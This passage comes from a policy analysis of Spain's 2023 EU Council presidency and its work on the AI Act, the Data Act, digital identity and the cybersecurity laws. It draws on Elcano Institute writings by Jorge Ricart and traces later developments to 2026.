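They were more descriptive about the AI Act itself. They explained that Parliament wanted specific duties for generative AI and foundation models on top of the general duties for all AI systems, but did not say whether they agreed. They correctly expected Spain to finish the negotiations during its presidency, and wrote that it was presenting generative AI both as an economic opportunity and as a matter of fundamental rights. They wrote that it "remains to be seen" how deeply the law would cover generative AI.

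Their point about Europe's weakness could support either side of the dispute. It helps the French, German and Italian case because strict rules might burden the few European developers trying to catch up, though they do not mention Mistral or Aleph Alpha, the French and German start-ups that were building such models. It also helps the case for binding rules because, as Tech Policy Press pointed out, the strictest tier would mostly affect companies from outside Europe. Their concern about market concentration also favours duties for model developers. If a few firms supply the models, the many companies that depend on them are in a poor position to demand information by contract.

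They thought cheaper open-source models might bring in new competitors. On 28 November, Spain asked the ambassadors a related question, which was whether they could exempt open-source models that pose no systemic risk. The final deal contains an exemption of this kind.

Jorge Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés best anticipated the dispute in a passage on the risk assessments that member states were preparing under the EU's new economic security strategy. They asked whether each state would treat generative AI as a security risk, an economic issue or only a matter for regulation, and recalled that governments had already differed in this way over the security of 5G networks. Days later, three governments worried about over-regulating generative AI openly opposed the Parliament, which wanted binding safeguards.

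### Data strategy, Gaia-X and the Data Act

Jorge Ricart (2023), *Geopolitical aspects of the EU's Data Strategy*, had made a similar argument about data at the start of the presidency. Elcano published it on 4 July, but the text had first appeared in June, also in a PromethEUs volume, so it reflects the Data Act as it stood before the political deal of 27 June.

Jorge Ricart thought that rival blocs were dividing the world's data into separate systems, with state control in China, a liberal approach in the United States and an emphasis on regulation in the EU. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protection the Commission considers adequate, which gives other countries a reason to adopt similar laws. But she cited the criticism that some governments use such laws to require domestic storage of data, or exempt their own security services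 from them. She concluded that the EU needed international coalitions and technology diplomacy as well as regulation.

She discussed two limits to the Data Act's scope. She saw the law as an opportunity for manufacturers, but companies feared for their trade secrets. Parliament responded by working on the definition of "data" so that companies would have to share raw data in readable form, but not the results of sophisticated processing, which may depend on earlier investment. The law also left out defence data. She attributed this to concerns that certain non-EU companies might weaponise the law. Her statement that the law excluded Airbus is hard to take literally, since the law sets rules for kinds of products and data rather than for named companies.

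Jorge Ricart worried that companies from outside the EU could comply with the Data Act and still use it to enter the European market with fewer safeguards. She wanted the EU to align the law with its export controls, and she wanted member states to apply those controls in the same way. This is a reasonable precaution, but she gave no example of a company exploiting data access like this, so it is hard to tell how large the risk was.

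She was more critical of the EU's digital diplomacy. Member states had agreed a first framework in July 2022, but Jorge Ricart wanted it to include sanctions or conditions for partner countries that violate EU principles, and perhaps stricter public tenders for companies handling sensitive data. She also doubted that the digital alliance with Latin America and the Caribbean, which Spain had included in its plans for the semester, would achieve much. The alliance had begun in March without a political declaration, and Latin American governments differed widely in their willingness to work with the EU. datos.gob.es, the Spanish government's open data portal, later summarised her analysis.

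In November she applied these ideas to Spain at the annual summit of Gaia-X. Gaia-X began as a Franco-German project and is now an association that develops common standards for sharing data and using cloud services. It does not run its own cloud. Its members want companies to be able to exchange data across providers while still controlling who uses it.

Jorge Ricart called Spain a "coalition magnet" in the EU, and suggested in her slides that it could exert influence through regulation, competitiveness and industrial policy. Outside the EU, Spain could be a "connectivity bridge" to North America, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Africa. She pointed to its strength in data infrastructure and its talks with other member states about joint digital infrastructure projects. Spain's role as a bridge follows from its geography, and fits what she and her colleagues had written about submarine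 cables in 2022. Calling Spain a coalition magnet is a bolder claim. That same month, France, Germany and Italy rejected the compromise Spain was offering on AI. Spain eventually got an agreement, but only after winning back the EU's three largest members.

Parliament adopted the Data Act on 9 November, the Council adopted it on 27 November, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 22 December. It was the only one of the five laws to complete the procedure during Spain's presidency. In the note of 24 November on the AI Act, Spain borrowed elements of the Data Act's wording on national security, because Parliament would not accept the Council's original exemption.

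### Digital identity and the two cybersecurity laws

Neither the data strategy paper nor the generative AI paper discusses the other three laws. Negotiators agreed on the key elements of the digital identity law in June and reached a full provisional agreement on 8 November. The formal votes took place in 2024.

The Cyber Resilience Act moved much further than Spain had promised in its revised work programme. The ambassadors agreed a negotiating mandate on 19 July, less than three weeks into the presidency, and Spain reached a provisional agreement with Parliament on 30 November. The Czech and Swedish presidencies deserve some of the credit for the speed.

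The Cyber Solidarity Act was the least advanced of the five at the end of the year. The member states agreed on their negotiating mandate on 20 December, which left Belgium to conduct the talks with Parliament.

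## The verdict of January 2024 and what followed

Elcano assessed the digital side of the presidency in January 2024, in the technology pages of *España en el mundo en 2024*. Molina and Tamames named Jorge Ricart among 29 colleagues who had worked on the volume. The technology pages have no by-line, so the verdict is best attributed to the Institute.

Jorge Ricart does not seem to have written an assessment of the completed presidency. The Elcano Royal Institute's English list of its digital texts has nothing by her between the semiconductor paper of November 2023 and January 2025. A Spanish-language paper she co-wrote in March 2024 is about the EU's digital targets for 2030.

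### What the Institute credited and what it asked for

In one sentence of praise, the Institute wrote that Spain had "led" important technology laws during its presidency, and named the AI Act, the digital identity regulation and progress on the Cyber Solidarity Act. It wanted Spain to keep up this momentum in 2024, but added that technology policy was also a matter of economics, security and international governance. Most of the section is about what Spain still had to do in those three areas.

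On the economy, the Institute began with Gaia-X, the association for data-sharing and cloud standards. Until some point in 2024, Spain chaired its governmental advisory board, which linked the national hubs, the governments and the Commission. The Institute wanted Spain to use its time as chair to promote open cloud infrastructure that would make European companies less dependent on others.

Spain also had to teach digital skills to people entering the labour market and those who needed retraining, and get more small firms and start-ups to use advanced technology. It could no longer rely on a good place in the Digital Economy and Society Index, because the Commission had replaced the ranking with national roadmaps. Spain was still 16th of 27 in innovation, which the Institute blamed on a shortage of research funding and how little research reached the market.

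The main security task was a risk assessment. The Commission had listed ten areas of critical technology and expected every member state to assess the risks they posed to its economic security. The Institute thought that a thorough Spanish assessment would make later EU measures, such as export controls and the screening of investment abroad, more likely to reflect the needs of Spanish companies.

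It described Spain as a facilitator of international talks in the UN's new advisory body on AI, on the Global Digital Compact (a UN road map for governing technology) and at the OECD.

These are sensible tasks, but the Institute did not say which ministry should carry out each one or how to judge whether Spain had succeeded. It also did not repeat, in the technology pages, its June 2023 warning that Spain had no cohesive external technology policy. Several of the tasks would need ministries to coordinate their policies.

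### How far Spain "led"

The word "led" covers very different amounts of work, as the stages of each law show.

| Law | Before Spain | Under Spain | After Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Council position; first trilogue | Four trilogues; provisional agreement | Final adoption under Belgium, May 2024 |
| Digital identity | Council position; deal on key elements | Full provisional agreement | Final adoption under Belgium, March 2024 |
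| Cyber Resilience Act | Several compromise texts | Council mandate; provisional agreement | Final adoption under Hungary, October 2024 |
| Cyber Solidarity Act | Commission proposal | Council mandate | Provisional agreement under Belgium, March 2024; final adoption under Hungary, December 2024 |
| Data Act | Provisional agreement | Final adoption | None |

The word "led" fits the AI Act well, because Spain handled most of the hard bargaining, though Belgium then had to keep the member states together until they approved the final text. The word is too strong for digital identity, where Spain turned a political deal reached under Sweden's presidency into a complete text. The Institute claimed only progress on the Cyber Solidarity Act, which is fair, since the governments agreed their negotiating mandate eleven days before Spain's presidency ended.

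Oddly, the Institute left out the Cyber Resilience Act, which is at least as good an example of leadership as digital identity.

Other tallies do not settle the matter. In Euro Weekly News, Ensor (2024) credited Spain with advancing four critical digital laws, reviewing two existing ones and signing four agreements. In *María González Veracruz and Carme Artigas co-chair the last Telecommunications Council* (2023), the digital ministry also reported progress on the Gigabit Infrastructure Act, which aims to make networks cheaper to build.

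La Moncloa, the prime minister's office, was strangely modest about AI. Its *Spanish Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2024) mentions "agreements to begin drafting" an AI law, although the Commission had proposed one in 2021. The English text is an unofficial translation, which may explain the wording. La Moncloa also noted that the presidency is meant to be neutral, so "led" can only mean that Spain organised the talks and found compromises.

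### Reviews of the whole presidency

García Llorente published Elcano's general review of the presidency on 10 January 2024. She thought Spain had done well and kept up a good legislative pace, citing the AI Act as one example. She also pointed out that Spain had inherited many unfinished laws, which left it little room to set the agenda or start anything new.

García Llorente did see Spanish influence on some subjects. She linked digital identity to Spain's long interest in European citizenship, which Spain had helped to put into the Maastricht Treaty. The link is plausible, but it is weak evidence that Spain influenced a law whose main terms Sweden had brokered.

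She was less impressed by *Resilient EU2030*, the report on open strategic autonomy that Spain had spent a year preparing with the other member states. She thought it might have been too technical and could have had more political backing. EU leaders did not mention open strategic autonomy in the declaration they adopted in Granada in October 2023.

Her main criticism concerned domestic politics. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez left the summit with Latin American and Caribbean leaders early to attend an election rally. The government and the opposition both took Spanish disputes to Brussels, including those over the proposed amnesty law and the status of Catalan, Galician and Basque as EU languages. García Llorente thought this had damaged Spain's influence more than the early election had, because civil servants do most of a presidency's work.

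In *The Spanish presidency*, a report for a network of European think tanks, Sánchez Margalef (2024) was more critical of the caretaker government. He counted more than 190 trilogues and more than 70 completed files, and named the AI Act as one of the four files that stood out. But he wrote that the lack of a full government until November had weakened Spain's ability to lead on legislation, act as an honest broker and, above all, guide debate about the EU's future.

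The record on the digital laws mostly supports García Llorente. Spain obtained the Cyber Resilience Act mandate four days before the election, and the full digital identity deal before the new government took office. A stronger government might have had more success with France, Germany and Italy in November, but their objections to the AI Act were about its requirements for model developers, and a newly elected Spanish government would not have removed those objections. The Institute itself wrote elsewhere in the January volume that the political turmoil had left a sense of a missed opportunity for Spain's influence.

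### Spain's own digital progress

The text closest to an assessment by Jorge Ricart is a March 2024 paper, *¿Están España y la UE progresando adecuadamente hacia los objetivos europeos* (Arnal, García and Jorge, 2024). It measures Spain and the EU against the Digital Decade, a set of 2030 targets for skills, infrastructure, business and public services. The co-author García is Emilio García, not García Llorente.

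They confirmed the Institute's mixed picture. In Spain, 64% of people had at least basic digital skills, compared with 54% in the EU. But specialists in information and communications technology (ICT) made up only 4.3% of Spain's workforce, slightly below the EU average of 4.6% and far from the EU's target of 10%. Only a fifth of Spanish companies offered their staff ICT training. Spain was thus stronger in basic skills than in those its companies would need to develop or adopt advanced technology.

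The member states also had to send the Commission roadmaps for reaching the targets by 9 October 2023, midway through Spain's presidency. By 20 February 2024 only nine had done so, and Spain was not one of them. Most governments were late, but Spain's delay is somewhat at odds with the Institute's praise for its leadership.

The January verdict does not mention one result of the presidency described in this paper. At an informal meeting in León in October 2023, ministers and the Commission agreed to promote a white paper on telecommunications as the basis for reform. Spain had announced in May that it wanted to rethink the telecommunications rules. It thus helped start a new policy, while its work on the five laws completed or advanced existing proposals.

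Arnal and colleagues also wanted the EU to make clear who was responsible for digital policy. The Council had more than 150 working parties, and digital laws went to several of them. Internationally, member states took the lead at the UN's telecommunications agency, while the Commission led in talks such as the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. The three authors called for reform of this system and for stronger technology diplomacy in member states that had little or none.

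### Jorge Ricart's agenda after the 2024 elections

On 6 June 2024, days before the European Parliament elections closed, Jorge Ricart set out what the EU should do over the next five years in regulation, investment and foreign policy (*Triple strategy for the revised technological policy of the European Union*, 2024).

She wanted the EU to apply its existing digital laws before adding more. It already had more than 50 digital policy files, and she expected the AI Act and the digital identity regulation alone to need more than 60 implementing acts, the detailed rules that put a law into practice. She wanted national authorities to have trained staff. She also cited an estimate that 25 industries, from chemicals to hospitality, would need to do more legal work to comply.

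Her investment figures show why she thought regulation was not enough. The Commission had proposed €10 billion for STEP, a platform to fund strategic technologies, but governments and Parliament cut this to €1.5 billion. More public money also did not guarantee private investment. In 2022 the EU announced $7.2 billion for quantum technologies and the United States $1.9 billion, yet ten of the 15 largest quantum computing companies were American and one was European. Jorge Ricart wanted the EU to find out why. The comparison is suggestive, but large companies are often the result of many years of investment, so one year's public spending cannot explain the difference.

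She also found a use for *Resilient EU2030*, the report that García Llorente considered too technical. It separates technologies in which Europe has an advantage, those in which it could catch up, and those in which it cannot lead but needs a minimum capacity. Jorge Ricart thought governments could use these categories to decide what to fund. She wanted Spain's ministries to map critical technologies together, with companies and civil society. The Institute had set the same task in January, but with a less clear method.

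She repeated her 2021 argument about foreign policy, writing that Spain "still lacks a structured and coordinated strategy for technological diplomacy" after six months of chairing the Council.

Agenda Pública currently describes her as head of European affairs at Adigital, a Spanish digital business association, and as the first chair of a policy committee at DIGITALEUROPE. Both organisations represent companies that would benefit from simpler rules. However, she and Otero had already reported Spanish companies' complaints about regulation in March 2023, before she held these posts.

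Jorge Ricart's next text on the subject, *Priorities for the international agenda of EU's digital policy in the 2024-2029 mandate*, had less to do with Spain. In it she described a shift in the EU from open strategic autonomy towards economic security, and from regulation towards industrial policy. The text first appeared in a PromethEUs volume on 9 December 2024, and then as an Elcano Royal Institute paper in January 2025.

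Jorge Ricart wanted Henna Virkkunen, the new Commission vice-president for technology, to make digital diplomacy central to the job. The EU's semiconductor partnerships with Japan, South Korea and others mostly involved research, exchanges of information and early warnings of shortages. She proposed joint investment. She also wanted the Commission's AI Office to work with trusted countries on technical development as well as rules. She called for the EU to train its diplomats and set up regional digital hubs in its delegations.

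A long part of the paper concerns countries that want to join the EU. Bosnia and Herzegovina, for example, had no broadband strategy or national cybersecurity strategy. Jorge Ricart argued that such gaps were a matter for foreign policy as well as for accession talks, because hostile states could exploit them. This gave her 2021 argument a practical purpose. But she proposed so many priorities that it is hard to tell which the EU should drop if money or staff ran short.

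The EU adopted an international digital strategy in June 2025. A year later the Commission reported on the strategy's progress to telecommunications ministers, in a note that the Council of the European Union published as *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2026). The strategy meets Jorge Ricart's general call for a more coordinated approach, although many others had made the same call.

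### The laws up to December 2026

All five laws are now in force, but they do not all apply in full. The Data Act has applied since September 2025, except for some provisions that apply later, and the Cyber Solidarity Act entered into force in February 2025. The digital identity regulation required member states to offer their wallets by the end of 2026. The Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and its main requirements apply from December 2027.

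The AI Act has changed most since the Spanish presidency. Sánchez Margalef had expected it to be fully in force in 2026, but the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. That ban began to apply in December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

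The postponed duties are in the older part of the law, on high-risk systems, where Spain found a compromise on classification in October 2023. The duties for general-purpose models, over which the negotiations nearly collapsed that November, have applied since August 2025.

Jorge Ricart was right that simplification would dominate the new mandate, but less accurate about the form it would take. She wrote that the mandate "is not expected to create more instruments, regulations, or initiatives" and imagined governments applying the existing laws more simply. Instead, the EU amended one of the most important of those laws before its main duties took effect, and by June 2026 ministers were discussing a forthcoming Digital Fairness Act.

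Spain supported the change of course. On 8 June 2026 its digital minister, Óscar López, signed the D9+ declaration in Luxembourg, which backed the "ongoing omnibus process" as long as it kept the laws' objectives intact. The ministers also wanted a longer review that might lead to a "more substantial revision" of EU digital law. This is consistent with Spain's work in 2023 if the delay is meant to give extra time to prepare, but a second postponement or weaker duties would undo part of the bargain.

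### A technology foreign policy for Spain

Before the presidency, the Spanish government had planned a technology foreign policy of the kind Jorge Ricart had in mind. The Diplomat in Spain reported that Manuel Muñiz, then a secretary of state at the foreign ministry, had discussed the National Strategy on Technology and Global Order, which was to cover the next four years, with an Italian counterpart. There is no sign that Spain adopted it, and Jorge Ricart's complaint of June 2024 suggests that it had not.

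The cabinet did approve a general foreign policy strategy in April 2025, *Estrategia de Acción Exterior de España 2025-2028* (2025). González (2025), in *Los ejes de la nueva estrategia exterior*, identified its main themes as the defence of the European project, greater EU responsibility for its own security and a review of where Spain places its embassies and consulates. The foreign ministry drew up the strategy with the other ministries and included the ethical governance of technology among Spain's commitments. This partly meets Jorge Ricart's demand for coordination, but technology is still one theme of a wider diplomacy, the approach she criticised in 2021.

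The government has made more progress on technology policy at home than on technology foreign policy. In August 2026 the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) described AI as a "política de Estado", a policy of the state as a whole, intended to strengthen digital sovereignty, public services, competitiveness, security and citizens' rights. Spain has a national AI strategy to support this policy. Jorge Ricart had always said that a credible technology foreign policy needed this kind of domestic base.

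Spain has taken part in international work despite lacking a strategy. In her January 2025 paper, Jorge Ricart noted that Spain had become a co-facilitator for implementing the Global Digital Compact, one of the UN forums in which the Institute had wanted Spain to be active. Like the Charter of Digital Rights, this role suggests that Spain can gain influence on single subjects without a common policy. A strategy might still help Spain choose those subjects and follow them up when ministers change.

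### The D9+ since the presidency

The D9+ has not gained a formal role either. In June 2026 the Council of the EU still described it as "an informal group" of 13 member states. The group began in 2016 as a Swedish initiative for nine "digital frontrunners", and four more countries joined later, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *D9+ Ministerial Meeting for digital technology and connectivity in Amsterdam* (2025).

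It has nevertheless become more active in making proposals, as Jorge Ricart and her co-authors had wanted in 2022. Before the Amsterdam meeting of March 2025, the Dutch government planned to hand the ministers' declaration to Virkkunen, and business federations and start-up organisations from the 13 countries arranged to meet in the city at the same time. In October 2025, ministers signed another text, the *Lisbon Declaration*.

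The group's priorities changed over the same period. Less than a year after the Dublin declaration, *Effective and coherent digital regulation as a foundation for innovation and growth* (2024), the ministers in Amsterdam wanted to "simplify" and "deregulate", as Agence Europe reported in *Thirteen EU member states want greater "simplification" and "deregulation" in digital sector*. These aims are closer to what Guinea and Lamprecht had asked of the group than to the strategic autonomy that Feás, Jorge Ricart and their colleagues had emphasised. The Luxembourg declaration of 2026, however, covers both.

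The Commission and the country holding the Council presidency now take part in the ministers' meetings as associates. Cyprus, which held the presidency in June 2026 and is not one of the 13 D9+ members, also signed the Luxembourg declaration. A neutral chair can evidently join the group in a general call for simpler rules.
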